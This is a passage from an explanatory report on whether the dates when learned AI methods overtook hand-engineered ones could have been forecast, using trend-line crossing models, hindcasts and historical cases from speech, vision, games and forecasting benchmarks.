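# Could the dates when learned methods overtook hand-engineered ones have been forecast from earlier trends?

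## What counts as a crossover, and as having predicted one

People can make a computer do a difficult task by working out how to do it and writing that knowledge into the program, or by writing a program that adjusts itself to examples, which is machine learning. For a long time the best systems in many fields owed more to human design than to learning. Learned systems have since overtaken them in speech recognition (around 2011), image classification (2012), the board game Go (2015–16), machine translation (2016), chess engines (2020) and weather forecasting (from 2022). This report asks whether a careful observer could have forecast the dates of those crossovers from trends in performance, the price of computing, the supply of data or the opinions of experts. The answer depends partly on definitions, because a single crossover can have several dates, and a forecast reconstructed after the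 event can look better than it is.

Image classification is the clearest example. From 2010 research groups competed every year in the ImageNet challenge, in which a program trains on more than a million labelled photographs and then sorts others into 1,000 categories. The program may offer five labels for each photograph, and its answer counts as an error only if all five are wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the contest, reports winning error rates of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. Both winners used image measurements designed by people. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered a deep convolutional neural network, a many-layered program with 60 million adjustable numbers, which learned from the raw colour values of the pixels. Its error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which still used measurements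 designed by people.

### Incumbent, challenger and crossover

The *incumbent* is the largely hand-designed method established in a field just before the switch. The *challenger* is the learned method that later overtakes it, or was expected to. The *crossover* is when the challenger first beats the best incumbent on the field's accepted measure. In image classification, the crossover came in October 2012. The best incumbent result was still the previous year's 25.8% error rate, which no hand-designed entry in 2012 matched.

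Where a field's accepted measures disagree, there may be a separate crossover for each. The ImageNet organisers at first scored entries in three ways: by the five-label rule, by a stricter one-label rule, and by a rule that penalised confusing two dog breeds less than confusing a dog with a container ship. But all three gave the same ranking, so the organisers kept the simplest.

An accepted measure can also leave out how much computing a result took. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay written just before DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, Brundage argued for tracking several states of the art at once, one for small teams with modest computers and another for large teams with enormous ones. That seems right for judging how good an idea is, but it would also split many crossovers in two, because the challenger would win on big machines some time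 before it won on ordinary ones. This report uses the field's own measure without adjusting for computing, and treats the amount of computing as a possible explanation of the crossover's date.

For games the scoreboard is usually an Elo rating, a scale of playing strength named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If one player stands $D$ points above another, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

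$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win earns one point and a draw half a point. Suppose an incumbent chess engine has a rating of 3,400 and a challenger 3,300. With $D = 100$ the formula gives 0.64, so over 100 games the incumbent should score about 64 points and the challenger 36, perhaps from 12 wins, 48 draws and 40 losses. If the challenger halves the gap to 50 points, its expected score rises to about 43. At a gap of zero each side expects 50, and the crossover comes when the challenger moves above that. The ratings have to come from the same pool of players, though. A figure of 3,300 on a list of engines that play only each other cannot be set beside a human grandmaster's 2,800 from a chess federation.

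### Beating people and beating the old method

The crossover, when learned methods overtook hand-engineered ones, is a different event from a machine beating the best human. In image classification, the crossover came first. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, puts a trained person's error on the ImageNet task at about 5%, and the first program to do better was ResNet, a neural network, with 3.57% in 2015. Hand-designed systems had nearly disappeared from the contest by then, so ResNet's result did not determine which of the two methods was better.

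In chess the order was reversed and the gap was much longer. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and, as Brundage notes, its makers drew on a great deal of chess expertise instead of having it learn from scratch. Learned methods replaced hand-built evaluation in the top chess programs only in 2020, about 23 years later. In Go the two events happened within months of each other, which is probably why people so often treat them as one.

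The distinction matters for scoring forecasts. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted that they would pass the best humans in four years. Brundage judges that he was one year off, and calls the event he predicted a "crossover". But Yamashita's trend tracked the best programs, whatever methods they used, so it didn't commit him to a view on whether the program that beat the champion would be a learned one. His forecast of the human milestone was good, and it would have been equally good if somebody had reached that milestone by refining the existing search methods.

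The two forecasts also require different data. The best human players improve slowly, so a forecaster can treat their level as nearly fixed and needs only the machines' trend line. An incumbent program may be improving every year, so the forecaster needs trend lines for both the incumbent and the challenger, each with its own errors.

### Three dates for one switch

Even with the human milestone set aside, "when did neural networks take over image classification?" has at least three defensible answers.

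One possible crossover date is the first win on the benchmark, in October 2012. Another is the date by which most competitors had adopted the new method. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports no deep-learning entries in the contests of 2010 and 2011, one in 2012, and almost only deep-learning entries by 2014. The organisers put the change a little earlier, finding convolutional networks in "the vast majority" of entries in 2013. They also record 24 teams that year, against 21 in the previous three years combined. Some of the apparent switch may therefore have come from new teams that already used the method, and a forecast of adoption would have had to anticipate their arrival as well as the established teams' switch.

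The remaining date is when a product uses the method. Google showed a search tool for personal photographs at its developer conference in May 2013. In *Improving Photo Search*, Rosenberg (2013) explained that his colleagues had built models like the Toronto team's and found that they had double the average precision of the other approaches they had tried. Google then bought the rights to the technology and launched it in a little over six months. The product came out in the same year as the first contest in which most entries used neural networks. The dates need not fall in the order one would naturally list them, because a company with money and a good test set can adopt a method before most researchers do.

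In this field all three dates fall within about two years, so it matters little which one a forecaster meant. In other fields the dates could easily be further apart than the forecast error being measured. A forecast of 2014 might be two years late for the first win and exactly right for adoption. Unless otherwise specified, "crossover" means the first win, which usually has the clearest public record.

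### Engineered by degrees

Hand-built and learned systems differ less sharply than those names suggest. The ImageNet winner of 2010 started with two kinds of hand-designed feature, which are fixed recipes for summarising a small patch of an image, and converted the results into a longer code. It passed that code to a support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns from labelled examples where to draw the boundaries between categories. The 2011 winner worked in much the same way. Both systems learned, but only in the last stage. The Toronto network learned the features too, though its designers still chose the number and arrangement of the layers and the training procedure.

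Older speech recognisers and translation systems were also partly learned. Engineers fitted the speech systems' statistical models to hours of recorded speech, and estimated the translation systems' tables of phrases from large collections of human-translated text. The engineers themselves decided which separate components a system should have, what each should represent and how they should fit together. AlphaGo falls on the learned side, but it was not purely learned. Brundage points out that it kept some hand-crafted features and a tree search, a procedure for exploring possible continuations of a game, and that DeepMind did not train it end to end.

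"Challenger" has to be defined relative to the incumbent, as a system that learns from data a substantial part of what the incumbent's designers did by hand. A hybrid should count as a challenger if its learned part produces the lead. By Brundage's account, AlphaGo qualifies because it outperformed all existing programs even with its search switched off. Incumbents that borrow from the challenger are harder to classify. In January 2016, before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, an experimental version of the established Go program Zen climbed sharply in the rankings, reportedly because its author had added neural networks. Anyone plotting Zen as the incumbent through that month would have seen its progress accelerate just as its original method was being displaced.

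### What counts as a prediction

A prediction counts if somebody published it, with a date, before the crossover. A dated *hindcast*, meaning a forecast reconstructed afterwards from data available at an earlier date, also counts. The date can be a range of years if the range is narrow enough that it could have been wrong. "Neural networks will win in the end" does not count, even if it proved true, because it gives no date.

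This report requires a date and a measure because forecasts that had neither have a poor record. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, finds that most earlier attempts to forecast the field were not very effective, and suggests that vague targets such as "machine intelligence" may be to blame. It singles out one exception, a forecast about chess in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, which could be checked against a widely accepted rating scale.

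Published forecasts with dates are rare, so much of the evidence has to come from hindcasts, a term from weather and climate science. *The Critical Need for Hindcast Infrastructure in Climate Science and Sectoral Applications* (Anderson, Arcodia and colleagues) defines hindcasts as model runs produced retrospectively, using only the information available at the starting date. For a technology, this would mean taking the benchmark scores published by the end of, say, 2010, extending the trends for learned and hand-engineered methods by a fixed rule, and finding the date when they cross.

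Anyone who makes such a forecast in hindsight already knows the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a time traveller. If a visitor from 2035 asks you to predict whether humanity will find alien life before 2040, you can safely say yes, because otherwise the visitor could not yet grade your answer. Asking in 2026 when neural networks would overtake hand-designed image classifiers likewise reveals that they did. An observer in 2010 had no such hint, and also had no deep-network results on this benchmark to extrapolate from, because nobody had entered a deep network in the contest.

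The observer also would not have known which benchmark to watch. ImageNet is the obvious series to extrapolate only in hindsight. It was in its first year, and researchers already had Caltech 101 for classifying images and the PASCAL VOC challenge for classifying them and for finding objects in them.

Trying to correct for this may not be enough. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper, Fischhoff gave people short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some readers saw only the description, while others were also told that one of the outcomes had happened, which for most of them was false. In all 24 comparisons, readers who had been given an outcome rated it as more probable than the uninformed readers did, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The outcome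 they were given also affected how relevant they found the evidence. Readers told of a British victory rated the relevance of the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those told of a Gurkha victory. When Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, they still overestimated what they would have known.

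The size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one successful replication, from 2021 with 890 participants, and two failed ones, from 2024 and 2025. But the successful one repeated the experiment most relevant to hindcasting, in which people try to disregard what they know.

Later knowledge also gets into the source material. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. A search today for the computer-vision literature of 2010 may well favour neural-network papers for the same reason. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such leaks can help a forecaster. A language model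 forecast the answers to 93 yes-or-no questions and was graded by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with documents free of later information and 0.108 with documents that leaked strong hints or the answer itself, so nearly all of its apparent skill came from the leaks. The researchers had picked questions for which at least one document revealed the answer, which makes 0.108 closer to a worst case than to a typical one. The effect may also be smaller for scientific papers, which change less after publication than web pages do.

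It may be possible to correct a language model's score on past events. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how far such a test understates the model's true error, by comparing questions settled before the end of its training data with questions settled afterwards. That estimate requires many scored questions, and there have been only about half a dozen crossovers. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, cautions in its description of hindcasting that one successful run proves little, because a flexible model can reproduce a single episode by chance. By contrast, one of the climate forecasting systems that Anderson and colleagues describe has 200 runs, started four times a year from 1970 to 2019, though neighbouring runs are far from independent.

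These errors mostly make hindcasts more likely to succeed, so a failed hindcast deserves more weight than a successful one. If an analyst who knows the winning method and the decisive benchmark cannot derive the date from the earlier data, an observer at the time had little chance of doing so. A hindcast that gives the right date doesn't show that anyone then would have had a reason to extrapolate those particular trends.

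## Calculating a crossing date from two trend lines

The simplest way to forecast the crossing date is to draw a straight line through each method's past scores and find where the lines meet. Suppose higher scores are better, the hand-engineered method scores 80 points and gains 1 a year, and the learned method scores 70 and gains 3 a year. The 10-point gap shrinks by 2 points a year, so the lines meet in five years, at 85 points.

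In general, if the incumbent's score after $t$ years is $I_0 + bt$ and the challenger's is $C_0 + at$, the gap between them is $(I_0 - C_0) - (a - b)t$. Write $G$ for the present gap, $I_0 - C_0$, and $r$ for the *closing rate*, $a - b$, which is how many points the gap loses each year. The gap reaches zero after

$$T = \frac{G}{r}$$

years.

A forecaster can usually read $G$ off a table of results but has to estimate $r$ from past years. If $r$ could be anywhere from 1 to 3 points a year, the crossing comes between 3.3 and 10 years from now. The range for $r$ is symmetrical around 2, but the crossing could come up to 5 years later than the central estimate of 5 years and only 1.7 years earlier. The wait grows to 20 years at half a point a year and to 100 years at a tenth of a point.

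If the plausible range for $r$ includes zero, there is no latest crossing date. For example, if each slope has a standard error of 0.8 points a year, the standard error of $r$ is about 1.1, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 4.2. At the upper end, the lines cross in 2.4 years. At the lower end, the challenger falls further behind and the lines never cross. The probability of a crossing within ten years, which requires a rate of at least 1, is roughly 80%. The probability of no crossing at all is about 4%, so the forecaster cannot name a year by which a crossing is 97.5% certain.

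### A gap that shrinks unevenly

Scores don't move in straight lines, even when the long-run trend is steady. A random walk is a more realistic model. Each year the gap shrinks by $\mu$ points on average, plus or minus a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a bad year sets the challenger back for good unless later luck makes up for it. The time until the gap first closes then follows a probability distribution called the inverse Gaussian. The ordinary Gaussian, or bell curve, describes where the gap will stand at a given time, and the inverse Gaussian describes when it will first reach a given level. Its mean and variance are

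$$E[T] = \frac{G}{\mu}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[T] = \frac{G\sigma^2}{\mu^3}.$$

The expected wait is again $G/\mu$ years, the same as the straight-line answer. The walk lasts about that long and gains $\sigma^2$ of variance each year, for a total of $G\sigma^2/\mu$ squared points. Dividing by $\mu^2$ converts this to squared years, so the variance of the wait is $G\sigma^2/\mu^3$. Halving the speed $\mu$ therefore doubles the expected wait and multiplies its variance by eight.

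With $G = 10$, $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 3$, the mean is still 5 years, with a standard deviation of 3.4. The median is only 4.1 years, because a few very long delays pull up the mean, and the middle 80% of outcomes run from 1.9 to 9.2 years. These figures assume that the forecaster knows $\mu$ exactly, and uncertainty about $\mu$ would widen the spread.

The distribution gives the date of the challenger's first win, but the challenger may fall behind again afterwards. In the example, the challenger has a 62% chance of drawing level at some point within five years, but only a 50% chance of being ahead at the end of the five years.

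### Hindcasts of 53 technologies

The most thorough test of this kind of model used the costs of goods rather than benchmark scores. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered 66 series of costs and prices for technologies and products including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, plastics and beer, and kept the 53 that had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They modeled the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with a steady drift. For every possible starting year in each series, they estimated the drift from the five most recent yearly changes and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 hindcasts to compare with the actual costs.

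If the model is right, the squared error of a forecast $\tau$ years ahead, based on $m$ yearly changes, should grow in proportion to

$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}.$$

The first term comes from random shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The second comes from misjudging the slope, an error that grows with every year of extrapolation. With $m = 5$, the expression equals 1.2 at one year, 10 at five years and 100 at twenty. The typical error is the square root of this, so it is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one. With $m = 16$, the twenty-year figure drops from 100 to 45. The two terms are equal when $\tau = m$, so when the forecast period is longer than the record, most of the error comes from the slope.

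The real errors grew in about this way, but the squared errors were about twice as large as a plain random walk implies, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the model matched the errors well at nearly every horizon. Longer records also made forecasts more accurate, up to the 16 yearly changes they could test, which suggests that the underlying rates of improvement were fairly stable.

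That is encouraging for trend extrapolation, but the selection of series makes it look more reliable than it is. The researchers judged which technologies were improving by looking at each whole series, which a forecaster halfway through one could not have done. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A challenger that stalls or gets worse makes $r$ zero or negative, and the test left out most such cases. The researchers also found that faster-improving technologies fluctuated more. Raising $\mu$ in the variance formula while holding $\sigma$ fixed may therefore understate the uncertainty in a fast challenger's crossing date.

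Farmer and Lafond also worked out the probability that one technology will be cheaper than another at a given date. In the notation used here it is

$$P(\tau) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r\tau - G}{s(\tau)}\right),$$

where $G$ and $r$ are the gap and closing rate in logarithms of cost, $s(\tau)$ is the standard deviation of the forecast difference, and $\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. They compared solar modules, whose price had been falling by about 10% a year, with an imaginary rival at a third of the price that on average got no cheaper. The odds are even when $r\tau = G$, which is after $\ln 3 / 0.10$, or about 11 years. If the rival's price doesn't fluctuate at all, their formula gives solar about a 10% chance of being cheaper after 5 years and 78% after 20. Fluctuations in the rival's price leave the 11-year date where it is and spread the probabilities more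 widely around it.

They conclude that the method can "reliably forecast" such a probability, but their hindcasts tested only one cost at a time, never a pair. The formula also treats the two sides' fluctuations as independent, but an incumbent and a learned challenger may run on the same computers, and the incumbent may incorporate the challenger's ideas, as the Go program Zen reportedly did.

Plotting the trends against something other than time would probably not have helped much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up study, compared forecasts from time trends with forecasts from the total number of units an industry had produced. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

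### Raw errors, logarithms and reciprocals

Logarithms suit costs because costs tend to fall by a steady percentage. For error rates the right scale is less obvious, and the choice can move the crossing date by years. Suppose an incumbent stays at an error rate of 20%, while a challenger has gone from 40% to 32% in two years. In percentage points, the challenger gains 4 a year and has 12 to go, so it catches up in 3 years. On a logarithmic scale, it cuts its error by a fifth every two years and catches up in 4.2 years. The reciprocal of the error rate is the number of answers per mistake, which has risen from 2.5 to about 3.1 and has to reach 5. If it keeps rising by the same amount each year, the challenger catches up in 6 years.

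All three forecasts use the same two results, which can't show which scale to use because two points lie on a straight line on any scale. A longer record would show which scale makes the past trend straightest. Theory helps a little with the choice. A line through raw error rates must eventually go below zero, so it can't hold for long near the limit. Elo ratings are already logarithmic, since a fixed rating difference multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor. None of these lines allows for an S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off.

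Most challengers, like deep networks in the ImageNet contest before 2012, will not have a long record on the relevant measure, because a research group has little reason to enter a contest with a system that loses badly. A forecaster needs at least one result to measure how far the challenger trails and two to estimate how fast it is improving, but two results give no way to judge how noisy that estimate is. In Farmer and Lafond's calculation, the expected squared error, measured against the noise estimated from the record, is infinite unless the record has at least four yearly changes, which requires five annual results.

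### How regular progress in AI has been

A forecaster who can't measure how fast the learned method is improving might use the rate for AI as a whole. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, built an index of the best results on 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset, much like a stock-market index. It rises when a best result improves or a new benchmark appears. Benchmark measures like this, including chess ratings, doubled about every 2.5 to 3 years. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years, and computing resources about every two.

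To explain the difference in speed they used a standard formula from economics,

$$Y = A\,K^{0.2}L^{0.8},$$

in which output $Y$ depends on computing capital $K$ and the number of researchers $L$. The exponents came from the share of their output that research organisations pay out in wages, so only the overall level $A$ remained to fit. The model accounted for 93% of the variation in patents, 79% in chess ratings, 71% in language modelling and 66% in image classification. Douglas and Verstyuk themselves call this a small sample. The language-modelling series has only nine observations.

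Aggregate progress looks fairly regular, but that regularity is of limited use for forecasting crossovers. The index tracks the best result by any method, so it doesn't show the gap between two methods. Averaging thousands of benchmarks also smooths out jumps in a single field that may equal several years of its earlier progress. The percentages measure how well the model fits past data, which is easier than forecasting.

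The benchmark series have also grown faster in recent years, and Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that AI has been using a growing share of the world's computing. Revenue at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. An observer in 2010 who used the historical slope would probably have underestimated later growth.

### Language models against human forecasters

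One recently published forecast extends two trend lines to the date where they meet, but it predicts when language models will match human forecasters, not when a learned method will overtake a hand-engineered one. ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, tests how well language models estimate the probabilities of future events and compares them with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Half the questions come from prediction platforms ("market" questions) and half from statistical series such as share prices ("dataset" questions).

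*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reports a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Lower scores are better, and the best models had been improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, the gap of 0.020 would close in 15 months, which is May 2026 counting from GPT-4.5's release in February 2025, or January 2027 counting from the date of the article. The published projection is November 2026, between those two dates, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. As in the arithmetic above, the interval extends further on the late side.

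Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds repeated the exercise in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* in January 2026. This time the gap was 0.017, and the data covered three more months and included some new systems that outside teams had entered.

| Questions | Projected in October 2025 | Projected in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | June 2026 (November 2025 to April 2027) | June 2026 |
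| Market | March 2026 (March 2025 to December 2028) | August 2026 |
| Both, equally weighted | November 2026 (December 2025 to January 2028) | November 2026 (January 2026 to November 2027) |

The crossing date for the combined score is later than the dates for both of its halves, probably because different models led on the two kinds of question, so no single system matched the best model on both. The choice of measure alone moved the October projection by up to eight months.

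The results came in close to these dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, a system from Cassi AI moved ahead on market questions on 29 June. On the combined score, the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters. That is a weaker finding than equality, and the humans still ranked first overall in early July, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range* by Lightning Rod, itself an entrant.

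However, the systems that drew level differed somewhat from those in the original trend. The October trend line covered models that answered a plain prompt without access to news, while the leading systems in July could search the web and combine several models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a commentary from November 2026, puts general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised systems and predicts that they will match top humans by the end of the year. If that is right, the October projection was about as accurate for the models it described as for the systems that drew level.

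The human line had no slope to estimate because the superforecasters had answered only once, in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models overtook a snapshot of people working largely alone, and that superforecasters do better in teams that update their views. The company sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair. The Institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Even without new answers, Dominus found, the superforecasters' published market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August (higher is better), because the index depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of questions, which had become harder. The change affected both humans and models and could not by itself produce a crossing, but anyone fitting a slope to the published index would have seen the humans appear to get worse.

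A contest with hundreds of entries also tends to produce an early first win, because some entry will have a lucky run, and the lead may not last. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the benchmark's preliminary table in March 2026, but only one of them remained there in April.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the frozen baseline by matching a team of the ten best bots against professional forecasters on new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the bots' average score against the professionals, where zero means equality. The score was −11.3 and −8.9 in the last two quarters of 2024, then −17.7 and −20.0 in the first two of 2025. A straight line through those four results falls by 3.5 points a quarter, so in mid-2025 the formula would have given no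 crossing date. The bots then gained nearly 19 points in about a year, reaching −1.25 in spring 2026. Even the most favourable slope in a 95% interval around the line, a gain of about 2.8 points a quarter, would have been too slow to predict this. In summer 2026 the score was −0.26, and its difference from zero was well within chance.

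## Neural networks that looked ready to win around 1990

Neural networks had a first run of successes about twenty years before the crossovers of the 2010s. Backpropagation, a way to calculate how much each adjustable number in a network contributes to its errors, became widely known in 1986. Over the next twelve years, networks recognised speech, steered a van, played backgammon, read cheques and translated simple sentences. A forecaster who extended those results would have expected a general switch to neural networks in the 1990s, but the switch came around 2011 in speech and in 2016 in translation.

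One of the most striking early results was in speech. Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues (1989), in *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks*, trained a network to distinguish the Japanese consonants b, d and g. It got 98.5% right, compared with 93.7% for the established method, so it made about a quarter as many errors. But distinguishing three consonants had little practical use by itself, and the network's lead did not carry over to whole sentences.

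### Networks inside speech recognisers

The established method was the hidden Markov model. It treats a sentence as a chain of states, each standing for a speech sound or part of one. At every time step, typically a hundredth of a second, the model either stays in its state or moves to the next. Each state produces some sounds more often than others. The states are called "hidden" because a recording contains only the sounds. The recogniser searches for the words whose states best account for the recording.

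To do this, the recognizer needs the probability that a state $q$ would produce a given slice of sound $x$. Standard systems described each state's sounds with a mixture of bell curves. Because a speech sound changes with the sounds around it, engineers also gave it a separate state for each context. Renals, Hochberg and Robinson objected that such systems needed many parameters and massive amounts of training data.

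Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan replaced the bell curves with a neural network and kept the rest of the model. Their network estimates the reverse probability, that of each state given the sound, and Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

$$\frac{P(x \mid q)}{P(x)} = \frac{P(q \mid x)}{P(q)}.$$

If the network gives a slice a 30% chance of being an "s", and "s" makes up 5% of all speech, the ratio is 6. $P(x)$ is the same for every state, so it does not affect which words the system chooses. Tony Robinson's group at Cambridge built a similar hybrid, ABBOT, around a recurrent network, which feeds its internal state back into itself, so its output can depend on all the audio since the recording began.

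The hybrids soon competed with the best conventional systems in tests sponsored by the US defence research agency ARPA. The tests measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program*, by Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, lists two neural groups among the entrants, Robinson's and Morgan's, but neither came first. The French laboratory LIMSI had the lowest baseline error rate in the large-vocabulary test, 11.7%. In the 5,000-word test the lowest was 8.7%, from another group in Robinson's department, which used conventional hidden Markov models.

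ABBOT kept improving. Hochberg, Renals and colleagues (1994), in *Large vocabulary continuous speech recognition using a hybrid connectionist-HMM system*, reported gains from combining several networks and from better modelling of how long each sound lasts. In 1998, after about a decade of work, the Cambridge and Berkeley groups, with colleagues in Sheffield, entered a joint system in a harder test, which was to transcribe broadcast news. The official error rates were 20.8% for their system and 13.5% for the winner, IBM. Robinson, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News*, put the deficit at "some 30%" relative to the best systems, but the joint system made 54% more errors than IBM's.

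### Letting the error rate rise

In *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, Bourlard (1995) thought that the way the field judged progress was part of the problem. Researchers had tuned the leading method for years, so almost any sufficiently new approach would score worse at first. If they pursued only changes that lowered the error rate, they would stay at a local minimum, where every small change makes results worse even though a better solution exists further away. He described one method that eventually succeeded after first raising the error rate to 130%, which is possible because words the recognizer wrongly adds count as errors. Hermansky and Morgan joined him in a 1996 article with the same title.

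In the broadcast-news project, for example, Robinson and his colleagues tried a new way of summarising sound, designed to cope with echoes. On a development test, a network using it had an error rate of 39.4%, compared with 36.7% for a network using the standard summary. But when they combined each with their recurrent network, which had an error rate of 33.2% alone, the new summary brought the error down to 29.9% and the standard one only to 31.1%. Choosing between the two networks by their individual error rates would have meant discarding the one that was more useful in combination. Morgan, Ellis and colleagues (1999) gave their own account of the work in *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*.

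Bourlard's argument seems right about how to fund research, but it is little help to a forecaster, because a method that will win in fifteen years and one that will never win both start out worse than the incumbent. It is a reason not to read much into the size of the gap. To date the crossover, a forecaster still has to know how fast the gap is closing.

### A van that learned to steer

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took in a 30-by-32 grid of camera brightness and a coarser grid of laser distance readings, passed them through 29 intermediate units and chose among 45 steering directions. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 artificial road pictures. The network then drove the van along a 400-metre wooded path at half a metre per second, as accurately as the university's best hand-designed system. That system drove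 twice as fast, but used a more powerful computer.

The development times differed much more. Once Pomerleau had written the program that drew the roads, training took half an hour, while the university's vision groups had spent many months tuning their algorithms to reach similar performance. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that Pomerleau then had the network learn from a human driver's steering in under five minutes. VisionBib's bibliography *CMU Road Followers, ALVINN YARF MANIAC* notes beside his 1992 thesis that ALVINN had run on real highways in light traffic at 55 miles per hour, nearly fifty times the speed of the first runs.

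Extending that trend would have been a mistake, because at highway speed the measure could improve little further. ALVINN output only a steering direction, and the rest of driving, such as dealing with junctions, pedestrians and heavy traffic, remained to be solved. Even in lane-keeping, the lead did not last. In 1995 Pomerleau and Todd Jochem crossed the United States with a computer steering for about 98% of the way. The computer ran RALPH, a program in which Pomerleau had returned to a largely hand-designed method of finding the road's curve.

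### Backgammon and bank cheques

Two systems of the period won lasting victories. One was TD-Gammon, built by Gerald Tesauro at IBM, which learned backgammon by playing against itself. Its network estimated the chance of winning from a position. The program used temporal-difference learning: after each move it adjusted the previous estimate towards the new one, and at the end of the game it adjusted the last estimate towards the actual result. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that the first version, after 300,000 practice games, lost 13 points over 51 games against leading human players, and that a later version, after 1.5 million practice games, lost one point over 40. The strongest backgammon programs since then have also used neural networks.

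Attempts to repeat this in other games were much less successful. Thrun (1995), in *Learning to Play the Game of Chess*, trained a network to judge chess positions, but it beat the conventional program GNU Chess in only about 13% of games. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski (1994), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, trained a small network that beat a commercial program, but on a reduced 9-by-9 board and with the opponent at a low setting.

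The difference probably lies in the games. Dice multiply the possible continuations in backgammon, so conventional programs could not look far ahead, and judging the current position well mattered a great deal. In chess, a deep search with a fast, crude evaluation was very strong, and Thrun's network took about a hundred times as long as GNU Chess to evaluate a position. Pollack and Blair (1997), in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, add that the dice push a self-taught player into varied positions. They produced a respectable backgammon player with a far simpler learning procedure, which suggests that some of the success credited to the algorithm was due to the game.

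LeNet, a convolutional network from AT&T's laboratories, won in an equally narrow area. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes a cheque reader built around LeNet that was tested on 646 business cheques. With errors held at 1%, it read 82% of the amounts correctly and left the other 17% for a person to read. The previous system read 68% correctly. Banks had been using the new reader since 1996, and it processed millions of cheques a day.

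LeNet's lead was much smaller on single handwritten digits. Its best version had an error rate of 0.7%, compared with 0.8% for a support vector machine, the type of classifier used in the winning ImageNet entry of 2010. Digit images are also small and centred, and fall into only ten classes. LeNet-5 had about 60,000 parameters, a thousandth as many as the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. LeNet's success at reading cheques and its margin on digits therefore did not indicate how well a network would do on photographs.

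### Translation without a common test

In 1997 two Spanish groups built translation systems whose design now looks familiar. In *Recursive Hetero-associative Memories for Translation*, Forcada and Ñeco used one network to compress a sentence into a list of numbers and another to produce the translation from that list. In *Machine Translation Using Neural Networks and Finite-State Models*, Castaño, Casacuberta and Vidal compared recurrent networks with simple rule-like machines that also learned from examples, on a deliberately simple artificial task.

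Meanwhile, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1993), in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, had fitted IBM's statistical models to about 1.8 million pairs of English and French sentences. Nobody ran the neural systems on comparable data, so nobody could measure the gap between the two approaches or how fast it was closing. Koehn (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation*, thinks the networks needed far more computing power than anyone had at the time, and says that researchers dropped the idea for almost two decades. Even an observer who recognised the right design in 1997 could not have forecast when it would succeed.

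### Why speech took so long

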